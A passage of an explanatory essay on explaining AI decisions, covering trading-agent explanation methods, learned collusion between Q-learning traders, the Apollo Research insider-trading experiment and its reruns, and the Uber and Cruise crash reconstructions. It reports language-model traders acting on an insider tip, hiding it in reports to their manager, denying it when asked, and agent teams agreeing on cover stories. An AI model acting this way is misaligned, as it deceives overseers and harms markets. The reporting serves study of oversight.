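The rule makes sense, since a long queue of buyers suggests that the price is about to rise. Knowing the rule also lets anyone who supervises the agent see that a spoofer's large buy orders might trick it into going long.

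Dispoto and colleagues plot the profits of both policies over six training runs and call the simple linear policy's performance satisfactory, but they do not give a figure for how much less profit it made.

The case is also easier to explain than most real ones. Trading was free, so the agent's existing position did not affect which action was best. The researchers trained the Q-values for only one round, which in effect values each action by its immediate reward. The agent was therefore close to a forecaster of the next price change, without most of what makes a trade hard to explain. Dispoto and colleagues say that the rule is profitable without transaction costs. With costs, it might well lose money, because it reverses its position whenever the longer queue changes sides.

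The explanation may also be unfaithful to the original policy. The linear policy is a separate program, and its weights explain its own choices, which may differ from the original's. The researchers found that the original relied on most of its inputs. So the rule about queues may show where most of the profit came from and still give the wrong reason for a particular trade. A firm can avoid the problem by trading with the simple policy itself. The explanation is then accurate by construction, but the firm gives up whatever profit the simple policy fails to capture.

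### Shapley values

Another approach keeps the original policy and divides the credit for a decision among its inputs. The usual tool is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort fairly.

Suppose an agent buys rather than holds, and it has two inputs, the order imbalance (how far waiting buyers outnumber sellers) and the recent price move. With neither input known, buying and holding have equal Q-values. The Q-value of buying is $4 higher than that of holding when only the imbalance is known, $1 higher when only the price move is known, and $7 higher when both are known.

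The Shapley value of an input is the average amount it adds across all possible orders of the inputs. If the imbalance comes first, it adds 4. If it comes second, it raises the gap from 1 to 7 and adds 6, so its average is 5. The price move adds 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its average is 2. Shapley values always add up to the full gap, which here is 7.

That is one of four conditions that Beechey and colleagues set out for a fair division. Two inputs that always add the same amount must get the same share, and an input that never adds anything must get nothing. If an agent mixes two policies, the shares must mix in the same proportions. Only the Shapley value meets all four conditions.

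Separately, the two inputs add 4 and 1, and the other 2 of the total 7 appears only when both are present. Perhaps the agent has learned that a queue of buyers means more when the price is already rising. The Shapley method splits this joint effect equally between the inputs, giving shares of 5 and 2, and nobody could recover the joint effect from those shares.

The figure for one input alone also depends partly on an assumption, because the agent never sees a market with an input missing and someone has to choose what to put in its place. Price moves drawn from the whole data set can pair a long queue of buyers with a collapsing price, which may never happen in practice. Using only price moves that usually occur with such a queue avoids this, but it can give credit to an input that the agent ignores if that input is correlated with one the agent uses.

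This choice can change the explanation. In Beechey and colleagues' example of the vehicle at the junction, the sign shows a direction and a distance. If the vehicle would choose at random on seeing only the distance, the direction gets all the credit for the right turn. If it would turn right on seeing either one alone, the direction and the distance get half the credit each. The explanations differ even though both vehicles behave identically whenever the whole sign is visible.

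Shapley values for Q-values also explain only the agent's estimate. In the example, an engineer learns why the agent valued buying at $7 more than holding, but not whether buying was worth $7 more, or which later profits and costs made up that amount.

### Splitting the reward

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, splits the reward into types that people understand, to compare two actions by the trade-offs between them. The agent keeps a separate Q-value for each type, and the ordinary Q-value is their sum.

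Suppose an agent with a large holding sells most of it. Its Q-values, in dollars, might look like this, with risk entered as a penalty for possible losses:

| | Profit | Trading cost | Risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | 2 | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| Hold | 6 | 0 | −12 | −6 |
| Sell minus hold | −4 | −3 | +11 | +4 |

The agent estimated that selling would bring less profit and higher costs, but would reduce risk enough to be better by $4 overall. A manager who thinks the penalty for risk is too high can see from this contrastive explanation what to change. Juozapaitis and colleagues also propose a shorter version that gives only enough of the advantages to outweigh all the disadvantages. Here that would be the risk figure alone, since 11 is more than 4 + 3.

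The agent has to calculate each part assuming that it will keep following its whole policy. If it calculated the profit column as though it would pursue only profit from then on, that column would describe a different agent, and the columns would no longer add up to the values it used to choose.

The method depends on how the engineers wrote the reward. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained agents whose basic reward is the return on the agent's position, minus the cost of trading, minus a penalty for being invested during a market crash. This reward could be split into profit, cost and risk, but the part labelled "profit" would already include an adjustment for risk, because the formula divides both the return and the trading cost by recent volatility.

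Reward decomposition doesn't show which inputs affected the agent's estimates, so a reader can't tell from the table whether the estimated risk came from a falling price, a thin order book or the time of day. The table also doesn't show when the agent expects each reward. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) splits the Q-value by time instead, into the reward the agent expects at each future step. The $4 gap might then consist of an immediate $3 loss from trading costs and a $7 gain over the next hour.

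### Tests of faithfulness

There seem to be few tests of whether these explanations are faithful for trading agents. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) points to one reason: recent frameworks for evaluating explanations mostly suit models that make one-off predictions and do not carry over directly to agents in a changing environment.

Aldridge and colleagues came fairly close. They trained three kinds of agent, each with a different reward, on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. One got a bonus for following recent price trends, like an investor who joins a rush. Another, a stand-in for a manipulator, got a bonus for trading a lot. The third received extra penalties for volatility and frequent trading. The researchers then used SHAP, a common way of approximating Shapley values, to see whether each agent relied on the inputs one would expect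 from its reward.

Each agent's main inputs broadly matched its reward. The trend-follower relied most on price changes over the past 24 hours and the past four, and the manipulator on short-term volatility and its current position. But the time of day was among the top three inputs for every agent, though it appears in none of the rewards. Aldridge and colleagues think this reflects the daily rhythm of crypto trading. They may be right, but their explanation shows how easy it is to find a plausible reason for any result. The results also come from one training run per set-up, and in two cases the cautious agent learned never to invest.

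This checked whether the explanations were plausible. To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers would have to change an input that it credits, leave the others alone, and see whether the agent's choice changes as the explanation implies. To test a reward decomposition, they could run the agent forward many times from the same state in a simulator and compare the profits, costs and risks with the agent's estimates. Three raters scored the written traces of *AlphaQuanter* (2025), a trader built on a language model, on 50 inputs. They judged whether the claims fitted the evidence, not whether the claims caused the trade.

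User studies are uncommon too. Saulières reviewed 238 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, and 55 included a user study. Saulières also found 176 works that explain whole policies and 90 that explain single actions, but only 13 that explain a sequence of actions. This gap matters for trading because a loss often builds up over many small orders.

### Learning traders that stop competing

All of these methods explain one agent at a time, but how agents behave together can matter more. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated markets in which agents learned to earn more than they would have under competition, without communicating or being told to cooperate.

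Each simulated market had two learning traders that knew the true value of an asset. They used Q-learning, and each received only its own profit as a reward. The other participants were noise traders, who buy and sell at random; investors who respond to the price but not to news; and a market maker, who sets the price after seeing the total flow of orders. A new asset appeared in every period.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows what they had to gain. Suppose that an asset usually worth $100 is really worth $112, and that each unit the two traders buy raises the price by $1. If they compete, each buys four units, the price rises to $108, and each makes $4 a unit, or $16 in total. If each buys only three, the price rises to $106 and each makes $18. But restraint is hard to sustain, because a trader that buys four while the other buys three makes $20 and leaves its rival with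 $15.

Dou and colleagues measure profits on a scale from 0 (full competition) to 1 (a perfect cartel). With little random trading, their agents averaged about 0.75 over 1,000 simulations, and their profits were about 10 per cent above the competitive level. Higher profits came with prices that reflected the assets' true values less accurately, and with markets where it was harder to trade without moving the price.

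The agents kept this up through a price-trigger strategy. Each agent's state included the previous period's price and true value. Both agents traded cautiously as long as the price moved only moderately. If it moved too far, which could mean that one of them had traded aggressively, both traded aggressively in the next period and less so in the one after. Profits fell for both, and the agents then went back to trading cautiously.

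The researchers tested this account by interfering with the market. They forced one agent to trade more for a single period. That agent gained and its rival lost, but in the next period both traded aggressively and did badly. The researchers also added unexpected orders from noise traders. A disturbance equal to 0.25 per cent of an agent's usual order produced no reaction on average. Disturbances of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent all produced aggressive trading of similar strength, as expected from a trigger. Finally, they removed the previous price from what the agents could observe. The agents could no longer learn the strategy, and the extra profit fell to zero. This is unusually good evidence for an explanation of learned trading, because removing the supposed cause removed the effect.

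The agents learned this strategy without reasoning about each other. Early on, while both traded mostly at random, aggressive trading earned more. As random exploration faded, both agents traded aggressively, which lowered their profits and, in turn, the Q-values of aggressive trading. Eventually, cautious trading had the higher Q-value after moderate price moves. Once both agents traded cautiously, price moves stayed moderate and profits rose, which further raised the Q-value of cautious trading.

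In markets with a lot of random trading, the price was too noisy for either agent to infer what the other had done, yet profits stayed above the competitive level because of a flaw in how the agents learned. If noise traders bought at the same moment as an agent that was buying heavily, the price jumped and the agent lost a lot. It then gave aggressive buying a very low Q-value and rarely tried it again, so it never found out that it had been unlucky. By contrast, after a lucky gain the agent repeated the action and corrected its estimate. Unlucky losses like this affect large orders most, so both agents ended up too cautious, and both profited from it. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity", and call the price-trigger kind collusion through "artificial intelligence".

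### Why each policy can look harmless alone

These agents are about as transparent as a learned trader can be. Each agent's policy comes from a table rather than a neural network. The table has 46,500 entries, one for each combination of 31 prices, ten past values, ten current values and 15 order sizes, and an auditor could read every one.

An auditor with only one agent's table might still find nothing wrong. The agent usually places modest orders, as any large trader does to avoid pushing the price against itself. It trades more after a large price move, which could be an ordinary response to market conditions. A reward decomposition would show only the agent's own profit. Shapley values would give some credit to the previous price, but they would do the same for many lawful strategies. The auditor would find even less in the noisy markets, because there the agent does not respond to its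 rival at all and just seems to trade cautiously.

A better question for the auditor is the contrastive one of why the agent bought three units when four would have earned more immediately. In the simplified example, buying four brings an extra $2 now. If both agents then buy four for the next two periods, each earns $16 instead of $18 per period, losing $4 in total. Splitting the Q-value by time would show a gain followed by a larger loss, but not that the loss comes from the other agent's response. To see that, the auditor would have to run the agents together, force one to change its order, and watch how the other responds.

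A regulator could limit how much such agents remember, since the price-trigger strategy depends on the previous price. Dou and colleagues warn that this could worsen the second kind of collusion, because simpler agents may be more likely to abandon aggressive trading too early. So a regulator would need to know which mechanism is at work before choosing a remedy, and may not be able to tell from profits alone. In one pair of simulations with very different amounts of random trading, each agent earned about 54 on average under either mechanism.

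### How realistic the simulations are

Critics have objected to both the finding's wording and its realism. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, argues that collusion means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues say there was no agreement, communication or intent. He has a point about the word, especially for the noisy markets. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that the second mechanism might not count as collusion in the terminology of earlier research on pricing algorithms. Other investors would lose the same amount of money either way.

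A more serious objection is the time the agents needed to learn. Their strategies took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one trade a second, that is between about eight months and nearly 1,600 years, in a market whose rules never change. Dou and colleagues reply that hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets, where billions of periods are feasible, before using them in real ones. That answers the objection about time, but their two agents learned by trading against each other, and rival firms would presumably train their agents separately. It is not obvious that a price-trigger strategy would still work against an agent it had not trained with. The second mechanism seems more likely to persist, since each agent could become too cautious on its own.

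The market is also very simple, since both agents know the asset's exact value and each asset lasts one period. Yang (2025), a finance researcher who discussed the paper at a workshop, describes it as a study of how the algorithms behave once learning has stabilised in an infinitely repeated trading game. In real markets, learning has little time to stabilise, and more than two informed traders usually compete. In the simulations, extra profits generally shrank as the researchers raised the number of learning traders from two to nine. Dou and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and say the next step is a model built on real data, with more advanced learning methods.

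In a presentation to a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) defended simulations because they can study trading algorithms directly, whereas laboratory experiments on people rely on volunteers who may not behave like professional traders. This is a fair argument about the traders, but it does not show that the simulated market resembles a real one. He also described newer simulations in which agents that plan ahead learned to push prices up together and then sell, causing bubbles and crashes. Goldstein says that limited data make such behaviour hard to study in real markets, so nobody can yet say whether or how often it happens there.

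## A language-model trader that misreported its reasons

The learning traders that Dou and colleagues simulated produced only orders, so the researchers had to work out the reasons themselves. A large language model, a program that learns to write by training on huge amounts of text, can trade and also report its reasons in plain English. Reliable reports would make its trades much easier to explain, but a 2023 experiment gave reason to doubt that the reports are reliable.

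### The insider tip

Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn ran the experiment at Apollo Research, an independent AI safety lab. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, play Alpha, an automated trader at an invented firm. Shkolnikov (2026) later recreated the scenario in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. In this version, Alpha learns from messages that the firm has had a weak quarter and needs a much better one, that the firm's researchers have found no promising low- or medium-risk trades, and that the market will probably fall. Then an employee named Sally writes that news of a merger involving a company called LING is about to come out. She adds that the news is not yet public and that management would not approve of trading on it.

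Buying LING shares because of Sally's message would be insider trading, the illegal use of confidential company information. After trading, Alpha had to report to its manager, Amy, who then asked whether it had known about the announcement beforehand. The prompt did not tell the model to lie.

GPT-4 traded on the tip in around 75 per cent of runs, according to Daily Sabah's *Experiments reveal GPT-4's troubling ethical behavior under pressure*. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on language-model traders, reports that when GPT-4 traded on the tip, it usually hid the real reason from its manager. The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often it did this kind of trade. The strongest instruction against illegal trading cut the rate to almost zero, but GPT-4 still made an insider trade in a few runs.

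### Private reasoning, trade record and report

Each run produced three texts that could be taken as the explanation for the trade. The model, Alpha, weighed its options in private reasoning that its manager, Amy, did not see. The trade record listed the order, and the report to Amy contained the reason Alpha gave for placing it.

Inquirer Technology's *AI bots can lie and perform insider trading* quotes the model's private reasoning from a demonstration at the UK's AI safety summit in November 2023: "the risk associated with not acting seems to outweigh the insider trading risk". The model then bought the shares, so the trade record was consistent with its private reasoning. Its report matched the trade record about the purchase but contradicted the private reasoning about the motive. When asked directly whether it had used inside information, the model denied it, according to the BBC's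 *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers*.

*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes a transcript from a later rerun of the scene, in which Amy asks Meta's Llama 3.1 whether it had known about the merger. In its private reasoning, the model mentions Sally's tip and continues, "I therefore need to formulate a deceptive response." But in its reply to Amy, it credits market trends and fortunate timing.

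Researchers could tell the reports were false because they had planted the tip and could read the model's private reasoning. Amy had neither advantage, and the trade record would not have helped her much, because a purchase just before a merger could have been luck.

The private reasoning is also the model's own writing, so it may not be faithful either. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) tested this with language models playing poker in a simulator that could check every decision. The models rarely acted against their own conclusions, doing so in 0.7 per cent of decisions for one model and 1.4 per cent for another. But in 13.9 per cent of decisions, an agent misapplied a rule it had just stated, so its conclusion did not follow from its reasoning. Private reasoning therefore seems to show what a model is about to do more reliably than it shows how the model reached that decision.

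### Objections to the experiment

The experiment used an artificial setting. Live Science's *ChatGPT will lie, cheat and use insider trading when under pressure* quotes Scheurer and his co-authors as saying that they had demonstrated "a single scenario", and Apollo Research stressed that no trade took place in the real world. Hobbhahn called the result "only moderately concerning" for the models of 2023 and worried more about later ones. Fortune (2025) still reported that deception of this kind emerged only when researchers stress-tested models with extreme scenarios. Hobbhahn replied that "what we're observing is a real phenomenon". Both can be right, because the experiment shows that a model can misreport its reasons, but the 75 per cent figure does not estimate how often a model at a real firm would do so.

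Shkolnikov objects that the prompt invited the behaviour by supplying the role, the goal and the pressure, so GPT-4 may only have continued a story about a dishonest trader. Language models also pick their words partly at random, so a model can give a false answer even when it assigned the true one a higher probability. The researchers respond to the first point that they never instructed the model to deceive anyone.

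Shkolnikov gave the rebuilt scene to two newer models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, and measured how likely each was to say "yes" or "no" before it answered. The preference for hiding the tip was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when Amy did not know where the idea for the trade had come from than when she had already seen Sally's message. Random word choice cannot explain that difference, but its size depended heavily on the wording of the question. It was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen when the honest answer was "yes", but only 8 points and 1 point when the honest answer was "no".

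Telling the models to present the trade as the result of public analysis also raised their preference for hiding the tip, by 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, compared with giving them only a motive to hide it. Shkolnikov concludes that experiments like these do not show that a model has a deceptive aim of its own. That seems correct, but it matters less for explanation, because a manager who relies on a false report has the same problem whether the motive came from the prompt or the training data. Real firms also give their traders targets and put them under pressure.

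### Reruns on seven models

The 2023 result also came from a single model family. Onyame and colleagues reran the scenario on seven openly available models from three families, with 14,000 runs in which a model traded alone. In their version, public research recommended holding the shares, so buying more went against the public evidence. An AI judge labelled the results, and a person checked the labels on 700 of the runs and agreed with all of them.

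The models traded on the tip in 35.4 per cent of runs. In 90.8 per cent of those runs, the model hid the tip in its report, and it nearly always kept up the false account when the manager asked directly. The trading rate ranged from 14.7 to 59.7 per cent across models, but every model hid the tip in at least 73 per cent of the reports on its insider trades.

Onyame and colleagues also varied the instructions and the pressure. The table gives the results when failure threatened the firm with closure and the model with deletion, as percentages of all runs:

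| Instruction to the model | Traded on the tip | Report hid the tip | Still hid it when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act lawfully and refuse inside information | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Manage the portfolio competently | 32 | 29 | 28 |
| Put returns first | 46 | 42 | 40 |
| Maximise returns, even by deception | 77 | 70 | 68 |

The instructions changed how often the models traded on the tip, but in every row of the table about nine in ten of those trades came with a false report. The models also traded less often when they read that regulators were watching closely, in 22.1 per cent of runs compared with 45.4 per cent when detection seemed unlikely, but those that traded hid the tip about equally often in both cases. A firm might therefore prevent most of the bad trades with a strict instruction and still be unable to trust the reports on the rest.

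Splitting the work among three copies of a model made trading on the tip more common. One copy gathered information, another recommended a strategy, and the third traded and wrote the report. These teams traded on the tip in 68.2 per cent of runs. Under the threat of closure, a single model instructed to act lawfully still did so in 10 per cent of runs, compared with 91 per cent for a team given the same instruction. In some runs the agents privately agreed on a cover story, so an investigator would also need the messages between them.

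Onyame and colleagues reduced this deception by training the models on general examples of honesty, none of them about insider trading. The share of runs in which a single model traded on the tip and kept denying it fell from 31 to 6 per cent. But under the threat of closure and without the instruction to act lawfully, roughly 60 to 70 per cent of the remaining insider trades came with a report that hid the tip.

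### Correct positions and false reasons

Language models can report their trading positions accurately. Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026), in *Language–Action Decoupling*, simulated a trading desk on which Llama 3.3 played two traders who told a manager what positions they held. The simulator recorded the true positions. The traders misreported them in 23 of 1,200 decisions when a false report could gain them nothing, and in only 4 of 1,200 when it could have won them more capital.

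In Onyame and colleagues' tests, where the same model worked alone, it hid the tip in 86.7 per cent of its insider trades. The two set-ups differ in several ways, and the traders on Zhang and colleagues' desk had no illegal trade to hide. Still, the comparison suggests that a model can report its holdings accurately while misreporting the reasons for them. A firm that checked its agent's reported positions against its broker's records every evening could find them correct for months and wrongly conclude that the agent's stated reasons were reliable too.

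A false account can also result from error rather than deception. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had language models trade in a simulated market where ordinary software checked each order against the rules. In one run, a DeepSeek model noted that a share had risen 15.4 per cent, past the market's 10 per cent daily limit. It tried to sell anyway and wrote that the order complied with all the rules, but the software blocked it. The software also rejected orders from newer models, from 8.9 per cent of those submitted by GPT-6 Astra to 18.9 per cent for Kimi K3, though some of these orders broke limits that the prompt did not fully show.

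Explanations like these can mislead a reviewer. Luo and colleagues asked four models to judge 128 orders that the software had rejected. Claude Fable wrongly approved 8 of them when it saw the order, the rules and the state of the portfolio, and 19 when it also saw the trader's explanation. Adding an instruction to explicitly check the order reduced that number to 2. The explanations had no clear effect on the other three models, so this may be a weakness of one model. Still, a firm that uses AI to review its AI traders should probably have the reviewer judge each order before it reads the trader's explanation.

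### Rationales in live trading contests

In Alpha Arena, a contest run by the startup Nof1, language models trade publicly with real money. In the first season, six models traded cryptocurrency derivatives. With each trade, a model had to give a justification, a confidence score and a plan for closing the position. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* says that visitors to its website can open a model's messages and see the market data the model received.

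Because of this openness, anyone can check whether a model that wrote about selling did sell, and whether its confidence was justified. Ren and colleagues report that confidence did not track performance, and that in one test a model's visible reasoning differed from its internal reasoning. A single case shows that this can happen but gives little indication of how often it does.

Checking whether a justification is the real reason for a trade is much harder. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that models given identical instructions made very different decisions over four Alpha Arena competitions. Each could supply a reason that suited its own trade. Profits do not help with this check either. Ross's *Zero alpha* compared the models' results with simulated random trading and found that none did better than chance. If a gain was luck, the model's account of the market does not explain it, however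 sensible.

### Checking the account against another record

An AI system's account of its own actions needs to be checked against a record the system did not write. Ren and colleagues rank evidence about a trading agent, with the agent's own explanation at the bottom and confirmation from an exchange or broker at the top. In their invented example, an agent puts its holding in the chipmaker NVIDIA at 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement shows 2,800 because one order was only partly filled.

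A broker's statement shows what the agent bought but not why. *Agentic Trading* (2026), another survey, recommends that any report a model writes after a trade cite the order number and a stored snapshot of the market. An auditor could then check whether the conditions in the report existed. This check would expose an invented market trend, but a report that cited a real trend and left out Sally's message would pass. To catch the omission, the firm needs a log of everything the model received, kept by software that the model cannot alter.

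Even that log would prove only that the tip arrived before the trade. To find out whether the tip caused the trade, an investigator could delete Sally's message and run the model again. A single rerun would be weak evidence, because in tests that Ren and colleagues review, leading models repeated their own decisions on identical inputs only 50 to 96 per cent of the time. The investigator would need many runs with the message and many without it, all on the version of the model that made the trade, which the supplier may since have replaced.

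## Reconstructing two crashes: Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

Self-driving cars keep much fuller logs than the language-model traders did, and investigators can often work out what a car registered and when, to within a tenth of a second. They did so after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in 2023. The Tempe log supports several explanations of why the car hit the pedestrian. In San Francisco, Cruise held the log but left the dragging out of its first reports.

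### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, well away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system was approaching at about 44 mph, with a safety driver behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. This table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

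| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Detected her by radar and estimated her speed |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Treated her as a new object with no history |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Treated her as new again |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Kept the label, so it could use her history |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane | Lost her history at every change |
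| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Treated her as new again |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Kept the label and used her history |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Lost her history and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Lost her history, recognised an emergency and began to suppress braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Stopped suppressing, sounded an alarm and planned to slow gradually |

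The safety driver turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

### Why a new label erased her path

The system predicted where an object would go from the goal it assumed for that type of object and from the object's tracking history, meaning the positions where the sensors had already found it. Working out an object's speed and direction takes at least two positions and the time between them.

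When the label changed, the system discarded the earlier positions. Judging from the lane widths, the woman walked about nine metres across the road between first detection and impact, so even one second of positions would have shown her moving steadily towards the car's lane. The sensors had recorded those positions, but the software treated them as belonging to several different objects, most of which had only just appeared.

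Predictions were little better when the label stayed the same, because the assumed goals were wrong for her. The system assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along it, so under those labels it predicted that she would stay in the next lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and assumed the object would stay where it was. It also assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from the movement of someone it kept labelling a pedestrian, but it never gave the woman that label.

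The log records every label the system assigned, but not the reasons for them. In one passage, the NTSB attributes the failure to the absence of a crosswalk. Elsewhere it says the system could recognise pedestrians but did not account for them crossing in the middle of a block, which would explain a wrong prediction but not a wrong label. The bicycle may have caused the mislabelling, but that is a guess.

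### Could the car have stopped?

The car was about 107 metres from the woman when the system first detected her, and it was travelling at 44.3 mph, or 19.8 metres per second. Uber had limited the system's braking to 7 m/s². Braking constantly at that rate, the car would stop in 28 metres, which is its speed squared divided by twice the braking rate (19.8² ÷ 14).

The actual stopping distance would have been longer, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. The system needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, which raises the stopping distance to about 41 metres and still leaves more than 60 metres to spare. The car could have started braking as late as 2.2 seconds before impact and still stopped in time, but at that point the system was predicting that a bicycle would continue along the next lane.

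When the system recognised the emergency, the woman was only about 22 metres ahead. Even if it had immediately braked at its limit of 7 m/s², the car would have needed 27 metres to stop. Uber had designed the system to first suppress braking for one second, to check that the hazard was real or let the safety driver take over. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. The system did not alert the driver when this second began. After the second had passed, if braking within the limit could no longer prevent the collision, the system sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

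The collision was unavoidable only within the limits Uber had set. Police tests found that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that stretch of road. At that rate, it would have stopped in about 21 metres if the brakes had reached full force immediately. The margin is too narrow to tell whether the car would have stopped in time, but hard braking would at least have made the impact much slower.

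### Three answers to the same question

An engineer asked why the Uber car hit the woman might answer that the software kept relabelling her and lost her tracking history each time. This explanation matches the log and shows what to repair.

A second answer is that Uber had not designed its system to account for people who cross outside a crosswalk. Its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its safety drivers told investigators they routinely met such pedestrians. Uber had trained the drivers to watch for them. It had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while its system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other.

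The NTSB gave a third answer, that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

The evidence against the driver is strong. A camera inside the car showed her looking down from about six seconds before impact until one second before. She told investigators she had been paying attention to the system's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction. Records from a streaming service showed that her account had been playing a television program for the whole trip. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding.

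Evidence about what would have happened otherwise supports all three answers. Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which kept an object's history when the label changed and allowed for people crossing mid-block. In the simulation, the car recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before it would have hit her and braked in time. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking with 20 variations in how she walked. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. The driver could probably have stopped if she had been watching the road.

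Uber's simulation cannot separate the first answer from the second, because the new software differed from the old in several ways. Uber could have tested each change separately, for example by keeping the tracking history but still making no allowance for mid-block crossings.

The log establishes the order of events, and simulations show which changes would have prevented the crash. Several would have, and which one matters depends on who needs the explanation. An engineer needs to know about the labels, a state that licenses tests needs to know how the company plans for foreseeable hazards, and an employer deciding whether to dismiss the driver needs to know about the phone.

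The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars parties from using its reports in lawsuits for damages. Still, anyone who reads only the first clause of the probable cause will probably blame the driver, which is the danger Elish's "moral crumple zone" describes. The rest of the report makes that hard to justify. The NTSB writes that people are "very poor" at watching automation for failures, and notes that Uber had removed the second person from its test cars about five months earlier and rarely reviewed the videos of its drivers. It addressed its six recommendations to Uber, the federal road safety regulator NHTSA, Arizona and an association of state motor vehicle officials, and most of them concern how companies plan tests and who checks those plans. The account of Uber's design and planning seems the most useful of the three for preventing another death, and it is the one that still applies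 when there is no safety driver.

### What the Cruise car did

On 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. It was part of a driverless taxi service run by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM). The woman was crossing against the signal when a human-driven Nissan struck her and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over, dragging her some six metres at up to 7.7 mph.

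Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to find the technical cause of the 2023 crash, and a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) released both reports together, with large parts of Exponent's report blacked out. The safety engineer Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the two reports' timelines into one.

Unlike Uber's car, the robotaxi had labelled the woman correctly and tracked her for more than half a minute. Nearly five seconds before it hit her, its predictions for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But the planner checked only whether either would get in the robotaxi's way, not what would happen if they hit each other.

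The pedestrian landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Exponent calculated that a command to brake at that moment would just have avoided contact. The car sent one about half a second later. Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided her, since people usually take more than a second to react. Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard, comparing the car sometimes with a capable robot and sometimes with a human. He is right that this matters, because the explanation for why the car did not stop in time is reassuring when the comparison is with a human driver but worrying when it is with a computer that reacts at once.

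Exponent traced the dragging to a chain of errors after the impact:

1. The collision detector relied on an inaccurate track of the woman's position and wrongly concluded that something had hit the side of the car.
2. For a side impact, the software called for a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop.
3. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane mislabelled, so the software did not accept the position and drove on.
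4. One rear wheel began to turn at a different rate from the others because the woman's body was resisting the car's movement. The software treated this as a malfunction and stopped the car.

If either the track or the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was. Without the wheel fault, it might have continued for up to 30 metres. Its left-side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

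How the software labeled the pedestrian mattered a great deal in Tempe but made no difference here. After a collision, Cruise's software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a person, so it was already applying its most cautious category. It got the pedestrian's location wrong, and better labeling, the fix that the Tempe crash might suggest, would not have corrected that.

Koopman reports that Exponent found no failed hardware or software, and he concludes that the design itself was inadequate. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. He argues that a car that has just hit something should wait for a person before it moves again, which would turn that one action back into a recommendation.

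### What Cruise told regulators

The first Cruise employees to respond did not know about the dragging. They had a 14-second video that ended before the car pulled over, and they used it to correct news stories that blamed the robotaxi for the whole accident. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer worked out from the remote centre's data that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. By the time Cruise met regulators that day, more than 100 employees had received this information.

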